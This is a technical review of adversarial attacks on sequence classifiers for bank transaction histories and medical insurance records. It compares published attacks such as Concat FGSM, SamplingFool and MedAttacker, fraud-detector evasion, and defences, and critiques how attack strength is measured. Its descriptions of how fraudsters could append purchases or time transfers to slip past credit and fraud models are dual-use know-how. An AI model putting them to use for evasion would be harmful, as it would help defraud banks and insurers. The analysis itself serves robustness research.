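*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (2021) reused the 1/WER form of NAD, and the text-only DILMA paper appeared in the journal IEEE Access in 2022. Papers from 2025 and 2026 do not seem to use the measure. *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data* (Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues, 2025), a paper on continuous time series that Zaytsev co-wrote, reports an attack's efficiency and its concealability separately. It measures concealability by a detector's errors, and its attack also tries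 to fool a detector while it searches. *Property-Preserving Hashing for $\ell_1$-Distance Predicates* (2025) uses the name NAD, but for a distance between two images.

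## Attacks on bank transaction histories

A bank's record of a client is a chronological list of transactions. Each transaction has a merchant code, an amount and a timestamp, and some banks also store the currency or location. Banks train classifiers on these lists to predict, for example, whether a client will default on a loan or close the account. Clients can add transactions but can't remove any. Even returning a purchase usually adds a refund and leaves the original payment in the list.

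In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, Fursov, Morozov and colleagues write that an attacker can often only add transactions to the end of the history, and they built several attacks around this limit. They also point out that neighbouring transactions, unlike neighbouring words, may have no logical connection, and that measures of similarity in meaning are much less developed for transactions than for text. This makes a strange purchase harder to rule out than an ungrammatical word.

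A thief who has taken over someone's account faces a similar limit. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) studies detectors that use summaries such as the money sent over the past 30 days. The thief can't set these summaries directly because they include the victim's earlier transactions. With the recipient's account fixed, the thief mainly chooses the amount and time of each new transfer. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) similarly notes that, for models that take a fixed set of fields, clients can often influence merchant categories or the frequency of their transactions, but not their date of birth or the age of the account.

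### Gradient steps on new purchases

The 2021 paper uses four sets of bank data. In Age 1 and Age 2, the model predicts which of four age groups a client belongs to. In Client leaving, it predicts whether the client will leave the bank, and in Scoring, whether the client will default on a loan. The average history length ranges from 42.5 transactions in Age 2 to 268 in Scoring. The target model trains on 65% of the data and a substitute model on the rest. The black-box attacks use only the substitute to choose edits.

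The attack they call FGSM is the step-and-round method from the DILMA paper, applied to one random transaction at a time. It averaged 0.33 edits per history in the DILMA paper. In their main black-box tests, they used 30 steps with a step size of 1.0, and the attack averaged between 1.79 and 8.69 edits.

Concat FGSM adapts the method to clients who can only add purchases. It adds k random transactions to the end of the history and runs FGSM on those alone. Suppose the history is 5411, 5541, 5812, 5912, and the attack adds 5732 (electronics) and 5942 (books). FGSM then changes 5732 to 6011 (a cash machine), so the new history ends in 6011, 5942. This history is still two edits from the original, because 5732 was replaced before the bank saw it. The Levenshtein distance is exactly k, however many times FGSM revises the added transactions.

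Concat SamplingFool fills the added positions with samples from a language model trained on transactions, and keeps the candidate that most worsens the substitute model's prediction. A sequential version adds one transaction at a time, choosing the one that most lowers the probability of the correct class.

### A ceiling of 1/k

For an attack that always appends k tokens, the raw WER is k for every history. The 1/WER form of NAD then reduces to

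NAD = (share of predictions changed) / k

The highest possible score is therefore 0.25 with four appended tokens and 0.17 with six. In the table, the target and substitute models are both recurrent networks. In the white-box test, the attacker uses the target model itself instead of a substitute.

| Test | Attack | Mean edits | Predictions unchanged | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 1, white-box | FGSM | 2.51 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
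| Age 1, white-box | Concat FGSM | 4 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Age 1, white-box | SamplingFool | 13.18 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Age 1, white-box | Concat SamplingFool | 2 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Scoring, black-box | FGSM | 8.43 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Scoring, black-box | Concat FGSM | 6 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Scoring, black-box | SamplingFool | 5.74 | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| Scoring, black-box | Concat SamplingFool | 6 | 0.73 | 0.05 |

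The paper calls the "unchanged" column adversarial accuracy and describes it as the share of examples that the model classifies correctly after the attack. However, its formula counts every unchanged prediction, right or wrong, and the published scores fit the formula. For example, Concat SamplingFool left 23% of the Age 1 predictions unchanged, so 77% changed, and 0.77/2 is 0.385.

In the white-box Age 1 test, Concat FGSM changed every prediction and so reached the maximum of 0.25. FGSM also changed every prediction, but scored 0.70. The authors had fixed k at four, and that choice alone kept Concat FGSM below FGSM. In a separate experiment on the same data they appended only one transaction, and the attack still changed between 80% and 99% of the predictions. By the same formula it would score between 0.80 and 0.99. Appending three fewer transactions made the attack slightly less successful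 and would have more than tripled its NAD. (The paper doesn't give the attacker's access in that experiment. It was probably white-box, because four appended tokens changed only 53% of predictions in the black-box test.)

### An average of reciprocals

FGSM's NAD score looks too high for its average of 2.51 edits, since 1/2.51 is only 0.40. NAD probably takes the reciprocal for each history before averaging, which gives a higher result whenever edit counts vary. The paper doesn't include the individual counts, but a simple split reproduces both figures. If five out of eight clients needed one edit and the other three needed five, the mean would be 2.5 edits and NAD would be 5/8 + 3/8 × 1/5 = 0.70.

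The same effect would explain the black-box Scoring results, in which Concat FGSM changed more predictions than FGSM with fewer edits on average but had the lower NAD. Suppose FGSM changes the predictions of 26 clients in 100 with one edit each, then makes eleven edits to each of the other 74 and changes seven more predictions. The mean is 8.40 edits, 67% of predictions are unchanged, and NAD is 0.27, all very close to the published figures. Nearly all of that NAD comes from the 26 clients who needed only one edit, and a failed attack scores zero however many edits it made. Concat FGSM makes six edits to every client, so its NAD would have been only 0.17 even if it had changed every prediction.

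If the real counts were like these, Concat FGSM would change 56% of predictions within a budget of six edits and FGSM would change 26%, yet NAD ranks FGSM higher. In the black-box tests with recurrent networks, Concat FGSM changed at least as many predictions as FGSM on all four datasets but had the lower NAD on each. The authors write that appending "results in lower performance scores" and treat this as the trade-off for a more realistic attack, but for Concat FGSM, at least, the lower scores come from the NAD formula.

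They also claim that changing no more than two tokens on average fools a model with a probability of at least 0.8. Among the black-box results with recurrent networks, only sequential Concat SamplingFool on Age 2 did this, changing 88% of predictions with two tokens. On Age 1, all the attacks changed about half of the predictions.

How well an attack transfers also depends on the substitute and target models. Concat FGSM changed 81% of Age 2 predictions when both were recurrent networks of the same type. It changed 20% when the target was another type of recurrent network and the substitute was a convolutional network, which detects short patterns anywhere in the sequence. The authors suggest that appended tokens generally transfer well because recurrent networks give more weight to the end of a sequence. But on Age 1, with a recurrent substitute, the attack changed 98% of a convolutional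 target's predictions and 53% of a recurrent target's, so the weight given to the end can't fully explain the transfer.

### What an edit costs in money

The one-transaction experiment on Age 1 tested whether an attacker has to spend much. The authors capped the amount of the added purchase at seven different levels, for which the paper gives no currency. Dividing each cap by the share of predictions changed gives an upper limit on the spending per changed prediction:

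| Cap on amount | Predictions changed | Spending per changed prediction, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.91 | 330 |
| 500 | 0.88 | 568 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 1,250 |
| 3,000 | 0.95 | 3,158 |
| 5,000 | 0.99 | 5,051 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 10,101 |
| 100,000 | 0.96 | 104,167 |

The authors conclude that the amount makes no difference and that the model takes most of its information from the merchant code. The larger caps did slightly better, but a cheap purchase was usually enough. NAD doesn't account for the money saved. Because k is 1, NAD equals the middle column, so it would rank the attack capped at 5,000 above the one capped at 300, even though the latter may cost a fifteenth as much per success. The real cost may be lower still, since clients keep what they buy and may have wanted it anyway.

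Carminati and colleagues measured their simulated frauds in euros as well as by evasion rate, the share of submitted frauds that the detector lets through. In one black-box scenario, the thieves aimed for 20 transfers of €2,500 from each victim, and in another, five transfers of €15,000. Each scenario planned 1,600 frauds. Against a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), the evasion rates were 63% and 62%, but the losses were about €0.65 million and €8.1 million.

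The transfers in the second scenario were six times as large, and about twice as many got through (539 compared with 260, calculated by dividing the losses by the size of a transfer). The evasion rate does not reflect this difference because it averages the percentages for each victim, so a victim with two attempted transfers counts as much as one with twenty.

*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) proposes limiting attackers to a financial budget and accounting for how much each success is worth to them. This approach has not become standard. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for fraud and credit models that read a fixed set of fields, still limits changes by the distance between the original and altered values after rescaling, and leaves monetary budgets to future work.

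### What an edit costs in suspicion

A purchase can be cheap and still look odd. Fursov and colleagues trained a recurrent network as a detector for each attack, with equal numbers of attacked and ordinary histories, so an accuracy of 0.5 is chance. They also measured perplexity and the share of inserted codes that the client had already used. These are the results for Age 1, with edits and unchanged predictions from the black-box test:

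| Attack | Mean edits | Predictions unchanged | Detector accuracy | Perplexity | Codes already in history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SamplingFool | 12.87 | 0.45 | 0.500 | 4.28 | 0.80 |
| Concat SamplingFool | 2 | 0.49 | 0.998 | 6.01 | 0.58 |
| FGSM | 1.79 | 0.49 | 0.493 | 4.71 | 0.57 |
| Concat FGSM | 4 | 0.47 | 1.000 | 17.76 | 0.11 |

SamplingFool and its appending (Concat) version use the same kind of language model and changed about the same share of predictions. SamplingFool made more than six times as many edits, yet the detector couldn't find them, while it caught nearly every history with two appended purchases. This is probably largely because SamplingFool scatters its replacements among the client's roughly 86 transactions, whereas the Concat attacks always add transactions at the end, where a detector can learn to detect them. On all four datasets, detectors identified the Concat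 attacks with an accuracy of at least 0.967.

A bank client can't carry out the attack that escapes detection, because that attack rewrites past transactions. FGSM also rewrites past transactions, and it doesn't reliably escape detection. Detector accuracy was 0.946 on the Age 2 dataset and 0.953 on the Scoring dataset.

Concat FGSM's choice of codes also makes it easier to detect. The codes it inserted covered 8% of the vocabulary, or about 15 of the 187 codes, and only 11% of its insertions were codes the client had used before. Its perplexity also suggests that the altered histories are unrealistic, but perplexity is a weak test of realism, because random codes drawn according to their overall frequency had a perplexity of 3.02, lower than any attack in the table, even though they were chosen without regard to the client.

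A detector with an accuracy of 0.998 would be less useful to a bank than that figure suggests, because few clients attack their bank's models. Suppose one client in 10,000 does, and the detector misclassifies 0.2% of both attacked and ordinary histories. Among a million clients, it would flag about 100 attackers and 2,000 honest clients. The attacks in these tests were also not designed to avoid detection, unlike the one by Sokerin and colleagues.

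The other defence was to retrain the model on attacked histories with correct labels. On Age 2, adding about 15,000 of these histories made the model robust to most of the attacks, though SamplingFool still worked to some extent. Age 2 has only 6,886 clients, so the retraining must have used several attacked versions of many histories.

### A tournament with a fixed budget

In *Designing an attack-defense game*, Zaytsev, Kovaleva and colleagues (2023) gave every attacker the same edit budget instead of using a combined score. They released histories of at least 300 transactions per client, with loan default as the label, and ran a competition with separate tracks for attack and defence. Attackers could change up to ten transactions per client. Each changed transaction's amount had to lie within the range found for its merchant code, and the organisers narrowed these ranges slightly to avoid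 disputes over borderline amounts. Software checked submissions against the limits before scoring them.

The score was the drop in the target model's ROC AUC, which here is the probability that the model gives a random defaulter a higher risk score than a random client who repaid. Accuracy would be a poor measure because only 4% of the clients defaulted, so a model that always predicts repayment would be 96% accurate.

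Suppose two defaulters have risk scores of 0.6 and 0.3, and three non-defaulters have 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The defaulter has the higher score in five of the six pairs of a defaulter and a non-defaulter, so the ROC AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. If an attack lowers the first defaulter's score from 0.6 to 0.15, that client outranks only one of the three non-defaulters, and the ROC AUC falls to 3/6, or 0.50.

A bank that refuses loans above a score of 0.7 would approve all five clients both before and after the attack, so the attack success rate is zero. Adding 0.15 to all five scores instead would move the first defaulter above the cut-off but leave the ROC AUC at 0.83. A fall in ROC AUC therefore can't be converted into an attack success rate or compared with one.

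In the first phase, attackers had full access to the target model, a recurrent network. Fifty-eight participants submitted 649 solutions. The model's ROC AUC was about 0.69 under the organisers' simple baseline attack, which copied ten transactions from a typical client of the opposite class. The best attackers lowered it to about 0.25.

At an ROC AUC below 0.5, the model ranks defaulters as safer than other clients more often than not. Exactly reversing a ranking with an ROC AUC of 0.69 would give 0.31, and the best attacks pushed the score slightly below that. The organisers had withheld the labels of the attacked histories, and participants may have used better models of their own to guess who had defaulted. Based on how the top score changed over time, Zaytsev and colleagues estimate that someone who obtains a model could break it completely in about two weeks.

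The defence track had 42 participants, who tried to protect the same network against the baseline attack. Their score was the harmonic mean of the ROC AUC on clean and on attacked data:

score = 2 · clean · attacked / (clean + attacked)

The harmonic mean penalises a model that does well on only one of the two measures. For example, values of 0.70 and 0.25 have a harmonic mean of 0.37 but an ordinary average of 0.475. The best defence reached 0.72, partly because participants had also built a better model for clean data.

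The ten best participants from each track then entered two solutions each for a tournament that ran each attack against every defended model except those by the attack's own author. Attackers didn't know the models they faced. ROC AUC fell by only about 0.05 on average, and by almost nothing for some pairs of attack and model. Zaytsev and colleagues conclude that the most effective defence is to keep the model secret. Secrecy gave less protection to the detectors that Carminati and colleagues attacked, where black-box evasion rates ranged from 54% to 100%. However, the attackers in that study could drop any transfer that their substitute model flagged.

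### The attack–defence matrix

After the competition, the organisers compared six models and seven attacks in more detail. Most of the attacks are greedy, meaning that at each of ten steps they try 1,000 candidate replacements and keep the one that most harms a guiding model, which may differ from the target model. The table shows the ROC AUC of each target model under three of the attacks, and the mean over all seven.

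| Target model | No attack | Random changes | Guided by recurrent network | Guided by boosted trees | Gradient of recurrent network | Mean of seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Averaged network | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Boosted trees | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Two boosted models | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
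| Five boosted models | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Boosted trees with filter | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small decision trees, which here take as input about 400 summaries of the history, such as the total spent under one merchant code. An attack guided by the recurrent network severely degrades that network's performance but has little effect on the boosted trees, and the reverse is also true. When the guiding model and the target are of different kinds, ten chosen changes do little more damage than ten random ones.

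Which model looks more robust therefore depends on the choice of attacks. Over the three attacks guided only by networks, the single boosted model averages 0.72 and the recurrent network 0.46. Over the two attacks guided only by boosted trees, the boosted model averages 0.49 and the recurrent network 0.69.

The averaged network applies the recurrent network to nine random samples, each with 90% of the client's transactions, and averages the predictions. This defence probably works by breaking up the exact sequence for which the search optimised the ten changed transactions. Removing them can't explain its success, because an average sample still contains nine of the ten. But none of the seven attacks is a greedy search guided by the averaged network itself, so the network's mean of 0.71 comes from only a partial test.

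The best defence adds a classifier that checks each transaction separately and removes those that an attacker has probably changed. *An Adversarial Robust Behavior Sequence Anomaly Detection Approach* uses a similar idea against malware, filtering out inserted fragments and classifying a program by its critical behaviour. Zaytsev and colleagues trained their filter on examples from several attacks, but no attack in the matrix was designed to evade it. An attacker who knew about the filter could search for changes that it doesn't detect.

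Another model used only features an attacker can't affect. No permitted edit can change its predictions, but its ROC AUC on clean data was 0.69 on one half of the test data and 0.63 on the other, compared with 0.75 and 0.72 for the filtered model.

### What ten changes leave open

With a fixed edit budget, researchers don't have to decide how much a second edit should count against an attack. If the budget is ten, an attack that always makes ten edits is not penalized relative to one that sometimes succeeds with a single edit. Anyone who thinks ten is the wrong number can repeat the test with another.

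The number of changes allowed still matters. Zaytsev and colleagues also attacked models that predict whether clients will leave a bank, using histories that averaged 100 transactions. Three changes guided by the recurrent network lowered that network's ROC AUC from 0.767 to 0.369, and five lowered it to 0.335. A limit of ten changes would hardly distinguish an attack that needs three from one that needs all ten. Ten changes are about 3% of a history of 300 transactions but nearly a quarter of the average history in Age 2. Fursov and colleagues found that longer histories were harder to attack and needed more added transactions.

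A budget expressed as a percentage is ambiguous unless it is clear which payments are being counted. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) studies models that look for illicit payments in a network of accounts. In its attacks, criminals redirect illicit payments to other accounts without adding or removing anything. The paper also tests an attacker who can redirect anyone's payments, which it calls implausible. If 1,000 payments in a million are illicit, a 5% budget allows the criminals to redirect 50 payments and the second attacker to redirect 50,000.

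More seriously, the tournament's main attacks replaced transactions that the bank already had on record. A client can't do that, and the results don't show what the same attackers could have achieved by adding purchases. Adding purchases also complicates counting if the model reads only the latest 300 transactions. Ten new purchases push out the ten oldest transactions, so the model's input can change by 20 edits, ten insertions and ten deletions, when the client has made only ten purchases.

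Zeng and colleagues show that an attack finds far more valid records when its search includes such rules. Using a set of loan records, they first attacked a neural network without applying the rules, then discarded every altered record that broke one, for example because the monthly instalment no longer matched the loan amount, interest rate and term. This left an average of 3.7 valid records with a changed prediction. When the attack recalculated the instalment after every step, the average was 2,071.0. When it also left alone the fields that a borrower can't control, the average was 2,832.3.

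Leaving those fields alone did not weaken the attack on the loan records. The 2,071.0 valid records were 73.2% of all changed predictions, so the total was about 2,829, almost the same as under the stricter rule. On a set of online card payments, the same kind of restriction cut the valid successes from 93.7 to 4.3, because the model relied on fields outside the attacker's control. An append-only rule could therefore have weakened the tournament's attacks greatly or hardly at all.

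The budget also doesn't limit total spending, because the amount rule applies to each transaction separately. Attackers score points for making reliable clients look risky, which almost no reliable client would want. A measure closer to the bank's problem would show how many likely defaulters could get their risk scores below the cut-off for a loan, and how much they would have to spend to do it.

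### Transformers and event times

Most of these results are for recurrent networks and boosted trees. Few published attacks seem to target bank-history classifiers that use transformers, the architecture behind current language models. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of trustworthy AI in finance, still uses the 2021 attacks as an example for transaction records. *Reinforcement Learning of Large Language Models for Interpretable Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2026) trains language models to detect fraud and describes their use in real financial settings as largely unexplored.

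Some recent work attacks transformers on related data. *ROBAD* (2025) tests classifiers that read a user's sequence of posts. It measures an attack by the drop in F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), which does not count the number of edits. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) attacks a transformer that reads loan data as a fixed set of fields. Different attacks lowered the model's ROC AUC from 0.901 to between 0.855 and 0.878.

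After retraining on examples made with the fast gradient sign method, the credit model had an ROC AUC of 0.952 on attacked data and 0.897 on clean data. The higher score on attacked data is odd. A likely reason is that the method uses the correct label to choose the direction of each change, so the retrained model can infer the label from the change. If so, the 0.952 is weak evidence that the model is robust.

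Edit counts over merchant codes also ignore time. Chakraborty, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Adversarial Attacks for Marked Temporal Point Processes*, attack a transformer that predicts when the next event will happen and what type it will be. Their attack reorders events and shifts their times, and they measure the change by

distance = Σ ( |(t′ᵢ − t′₁) − (tᵢ − t₁)| + ρ · [type of event i differs] )

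Here tᵢ and t′ᵢ are the times of the i-th event before and after the attack, and ρ sets how much a change in event type counts relative to a shift in time. The formula subtracts the time of the first event, so delaying the whole history by a week does not increase the attack's measured size.

Suppose a client visits a supermarket on day 1, a petrol station on day 4 and a restaurant on day 9. Moving the petrol station visit to day 5 gives a distance of 1 by this formula but a Levenshtein distance of 0, because the order of the codes stays the same. Moving it to day 10 puts it after the restaurant visit. The times, counted from the first purchase, then change from 0, 3 and 8 to 0, 8 and 9, and the types differ at two positions, so the distance is 6 + 2ρ. The Levenshtein distance is 2. The formula accounts for both the time and the code of a purchase, which a client can choose, but it matches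 events one to one and so can't measure the addition of a new purchase.

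## Attacks on medical visit records

A medical record is a sequence of visits, each containing codes for diagnoses, drugs or procedures. *Interpretable Representation Learning for Healthcare via Capturing Disease Progression through Time* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes the records that providers send to insurers this way. The visits are ordered in time, but the codes within a visit have no order. The edit counts used for text and card histories rely on every token having a position in a single sequence, so they can be wrong for medical records.

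### Counting edits to a set

Suppose a visit has the codes {A, B, C} and an attacker replaces C with D. If the visit is stored as a list, this counts as one replacement. Many models represent a visit as a binary vector with one entry for every code in the dictionary. In that vector, the same attack counts as two changes, because the entry for C goes from 1 to 0 and the entry for D from 0 to 1. Reordering the original list from A, B, C to C, B, A counts as two Levenshtein edits, although nothing has changed medically.

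Sorting the codes before comparing them makes the edit count for a replacement depend on alphabetical order. Replacing C with D in A, B, C gives A, B, D, which is one edit away. Replacing A with D instead gives B, C, D after sorting, which is two edits away (delete A at the front and add D at the end).

A count that ignores order only needs the number of codes removed, r, and the number added, a:

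code edits = max(r, a)

vector changes = r + a

The first formula pairs removed codes with added ones and counts each pair as a replacement. Any codes left over are deletions or insertions.

| New list for visit A, B, C | Levenshtein as listed | Levenshtein after sorting | Code edits | Vector changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, B, A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| D, B, C | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
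| A, B, C, D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding these counts up over a whole record works only if the visits line up. If a new visit {D} is inserted before the visits {A, B} and {C}, a comparison by position gives 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 code edits, although only one code was added. The Levenshtein recurrence solves this if its tokens are whole visits. Replacing one visit with another then counts as max(r, a) edits, and adding or deleting a visit counts as one edit per code. The distance in the example is 1.

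### Choosing a visit, then a code

In *MedAttacker*, Ye, Luo and colleagues (2021) avoid the alignment problem by only replacing codes. Every visit stays in place, so they can count the replacements. They attack models that use a patient's past diagnoses to predict whether the patient will develop a disease. The diagnoses are coded in ICD-9, the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases. The attack is black-box but has access to the model's risk score F.

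MedAttacker starts by estimating how much each visit matters, using the change in the score when the model reads one more visit:

contribution of visit t = F(visits 1 to t) − F(visits 1 to t−1)

Suppose the score is 0.10 with no visits and 0.30, 0.45 and 0.70 after one, two and three visits, so the visits contribute 0.20, 0.15 and 0.25. Dividing each contribution by their sum gives the probabilities with which the attack first picks each visit, which are 0.33, 0.25 and 0.42. Within a visit, it picks codes in a similar way, based on how far the score falls when it removes each code.

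The attack then tries up to ten randomly selected codes from the same category and keeps the one that changes the score most. The published formula picks the largest rise in F, which would help only when the model classifies the patient as healthy. When the model classifies the patient as ill, the implementation presumably picks the largest fall.

Reinforcement learning adjusts the probability of editing each position over repeated attempts. The reward for each edit is the score change it causes plus a discounted share of the rewards that follow. With a discount factor of 0.95, if three edits move the score by 0.10, 0.05 and 0.20, the first is credited with 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.95² × 0.20 ≈ 0.33. Positions with high credit are more likely to be edited in the next attempt. A greedy search could miss edits that work only in combination.

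The paper sets no query budget. An attempt with five edits takes up to 50 queries for the substitutes alone. The paper also lists a setting of 500 without explaining it. If that is the number of attempts, attacking one patient could take 25,000 queries.

Ye and colleagues give an example of a record from a heart-failure dataset with 23 codes over six visits. MedAttacker replaced alcohol abuse (305.00) with 303.93 in the second visit. In the fifth, it replaced low back pain (724.2) with a neck syndrome (723.8), and chronic airway obstruction (496) with 491.8. The risk score fell from 0.70 to 0.33, so the prediction changed from ill to healthy.

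These are three code edits, or six changes if each visit is a yes/no vector. If the model's input records only which codes the patient has ever had, there are four changes, because three codes are added and only 496 is removed. Codes 305.00 and 724.2 remain because they also occur in other visits.

### Five edits in twenty visits

The experiments use three sets of insurance claims, for heart failure, kidney disease and dementia, with between 9,540 and 12,320 patients each. Patients average about 40 visits, with between four and five codes per visit. The attack may replace five codes and can access at most 20 visits. Five codes are about 3% of the 164 in an average heart-failure record, but about 6% of the roughly 85 in the visits the attack can access.

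The target models are RETAIN (a recurrent network), SAnD (a transformer) and HiTANet, which also uses the time between visits. Each cell shows the success rate of MedAttacker, followed by the success rate of PWWS, the synonym attack on text that Ye and colleagues adapted to medical codes.

| Dataset | Test patients | HiTANet | RETAIN | SAnD | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 1,848 | 23.05% / 19.97% | 8.98% / 8.77% | 3.46% / 2.81% | 11.83% / 10.52% |
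| Kidney disease | 1,686 | 21.89% / 19.69% | 8.84% / 9.13% | 12.93% / 14.18% | 14.55% / 14.33% |
| Dementia | 1,431 | 26.83% / 25.09% | 14.68% / 14.26% | 4.40% / 5.38% | 15.30% / 14.91% |

MedAttacker has the best mean on every dataset, but its lead over PWWS on the kidney disease dataset amounts to fewer than four of 1,686 patients. PWWS did better in three of the nine pairings. MedAttacker makes random choices, so its results would vary somewhat between runs, but the paper gives no error margins.

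These rates also look lower than they would under the more common definition, which divides only by the patients the model classified correctly before the attack. Ye and colleagues divide by all test patients. If HiTANet was 80% accurate on heart failure, its 23.05% would be 28.8% under the more common definition. The paper doesn't report the models' accuracies, so readers can't convert the figures.

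The missing accuracies matter most for comparing target models, because a low attack success rate is a good sign only if the model is also accurate. A quarter of the patients in each dataset have the disease, so a useless model that called everyone healthy would be 75% accurate and impossible to fool. Ye and colleagues recommend transformers because MedAttacker succeeded against SAnD in fewer than 5% of cases on two datasets, but on kidney disease SAnD was easier to attack than RETAIN.

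An edit limit alone would describe this attacker poorly, because the number of visits it could access mattered more than the number of edits it could make. Against HiTANet on heart failure, tripling the limit from 5 to 15 edits raised the success rate from 23.05% to 30.52%. With the limit kept at 5 edits, doubling the accessible visits to 40 raised the success rate to 31.33%.

### Is an addition a replacement?

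Ye and colleagues allow only replacements, arguing that additions and deletions are replacements that involve a null code. This holds for counting edits if every visit has empty places, each treated as a null code. Adding a diagnosis then replaces a null code with a diagnosis code, deleting one does the reverse, and each counts as one edit.

As described, MedAttacker can replace codes in a visit but can't add or delete them. It can't add a code because it selects positions only from the codes already in the visit, never an empty place. It can't delete one because it takes substitutes from the same category as the original code, and the null code that would represent a deletion belongs to no category.

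Allowing additions as well as replacements would greatly enlarge the search. With 85 replaceable codes and at most ten substitutes for each, there are at most about 850 possible first edits. Adding any of the 8,692 codes in the heart-failure dataset to any of 20 visits gives about 174,000 more. An addition can also give the patient a new disease, while a replacement within a category at least keeps a related diagnosis.

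### LAVA and the value of gradients

The white-box attack in the comparison is LAVA, from An, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data*. It combines a saliency map, which shows how strongly each feature affects the output, with the target model's attention weights. It aims to make few changes and to avoid detection. Ye and colleagues compared it with MedAttacker only on RETAIN:

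| Attack on RETAIN | Heart failure | Kidney disease | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAVA (white-box) | 12.34% | 10.85% | 11.39% |
| MedAttacker (black-box) | 8.98% | 8.84% | 14.68% |

They suggest that MedAttacker did better on dementia because the dataset is small, which may have made the gradients inaccurate. But LAVA uses the gradients of the model it attacks, and these are correct for that model even if a small training set may have made it worse. A more likely explanation is that a gradient only approximates the effect of swapping a whole code, as with HotFlip, while MedAttacker measures that effect by querying the model. An attacker with white-box access could also run MedAttacker, so LAVA's rate isn't an upper limit on what such an attacker can do.

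LAVA's original result is hard to compare with these rates because it is reported as a drop in the target's AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve, from 0.5 to 0.08. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, and recall is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. A random ranking has an AUPR about equal to the share of patients with the outcome, so 0.08 may be close to chance if the outcome is rare, but is far below chance if it is common.

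Watson and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*, misreport this as a fall in accuracy from 50% to 8%. In their own test, RETAIN predicted deaths in MIMIC-III, a large database of intensive-care patients from a Boston hospital, and LAVA lowered its accuracy from 81% to 43%. This 38-point drop is about three times as large as any in Ye and colleagues' comparison, although the attack and the type of model are the same. The two tests used different patients and predicted different outcomes, and their edit limits may also differ.

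### Measurements instead of codes

Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, attacked a recurrent network that predicts whether a patient in MIMIC-III will die in hospital. The network's inputs are continuous values for 19 vital signs and laboratory measurements over 48 hours, each scaled from 0 to 1. They wanted to find measurements that clinicians should double-check because a small error could change the prediction.

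Their white-box attack looks for a new record x̃ that minimises

max(Z_old − Z_new, −κ) + λ · Σ|x̃ − x|

Z_old and Z_new are the model's raw scores for the current and the wanted prediction, and κ is a safety margin, usually 0. The sum adds up the sizes of all changes, and λ sets how heavily they count. At each step the method also sets very small changes to zero, so most values stay as they were. Sun and colleagues run it with several values of λ and keep the successful record with the lowest distance score:

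D = √(M² + 2P²)

M is the largest single change and P is the share of values changed. For more than half of the patients who the model predicted would survive, the attack succeeded with M below 0.15 and P at about 3%, or about 27 of the 912 values per patient. Those limits give a D of 0.16.

Counting this as 27 edits would make it look more drastic than MedAttacker's five, although each change could be smaller than an ordinary measurement error. Using D to score changes to codes doesn't work either. A code is either present or absent, so every change has size 1 and M is always 1. D would be almost the same whether an attack changed one entry in a vector of 1,000 (D = 1.000001) or 100 entries (D = 1.01).

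The sum of absolute changes is a slightly better measure because it equals r + a on a yes/no vector. But a sum of about 2 could mean one replaced diagnosis or 27 laboratory values that each changed by 0.07.

Sun and colleagues report results separately for attacks that turn a predicted death into a predicted survival and attacks that do the reverse, which most of the other papers don't do. The first kind was harder and relied on different measurements. Creatinine, a marker of kidney function, had a susceptibility score of 1.95 for the first kind and 0.46 for the second, a difference that a single average would have hidden. The score is the largest change at each hour multiplied by the share of patients for whom the attack altered that value, summed over the hours.

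### When only 1.5% of records are fraudulent

In the insurance-fraud data used in the CASCADA and DILMA papers, each token is a code from one visit, so the problem of unordered codes doesn't arise. The DILMA version combines the code with the amount spent. The direction of an attack matters even more for these data because only 1.5% of the records are fraudulent. A fraudster wants the model to classify a fraudulent record as honest, but an average over all records mostly reflects attacks on honest ones.

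Suppose a model classifies 10,000 records, detects 100 of the 150 frauds and raises no false alarms. Attack P makes the model classify 80 of the detected frauds as legitimate. Attack Q makes it classify 2,000 legitimate records as fraudulent. Both attacks use one edit per record.

| | Attack P | Attack Q |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | 0.008 | 0.20 |
| NAD, 1/WER form | 0.008 | 0.20 |
| Detected frauds that now pass | 80% | 0% |

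By the first two measures, the attack that is useless to a fraudster is 25 times as strong.

In the DILMA paper, Fursov and colleagues report an NAD of 0.21 for HotFlip and 0.06 for DILMA on these data. If the attacked records contained the usual 1.5% of frauds, those frauds could contribute at most 0.015. The target model's accuracy was 99%, so corrected mistakes could add about 0.01. The remaining 0.185 of HotFlip's score and 0.035 of DILMA's must come from honest patients the model newly flagged as fraudsters. An attack that hid every fraud with one edit and changed nothing else would score 0.015 and rank far below both.

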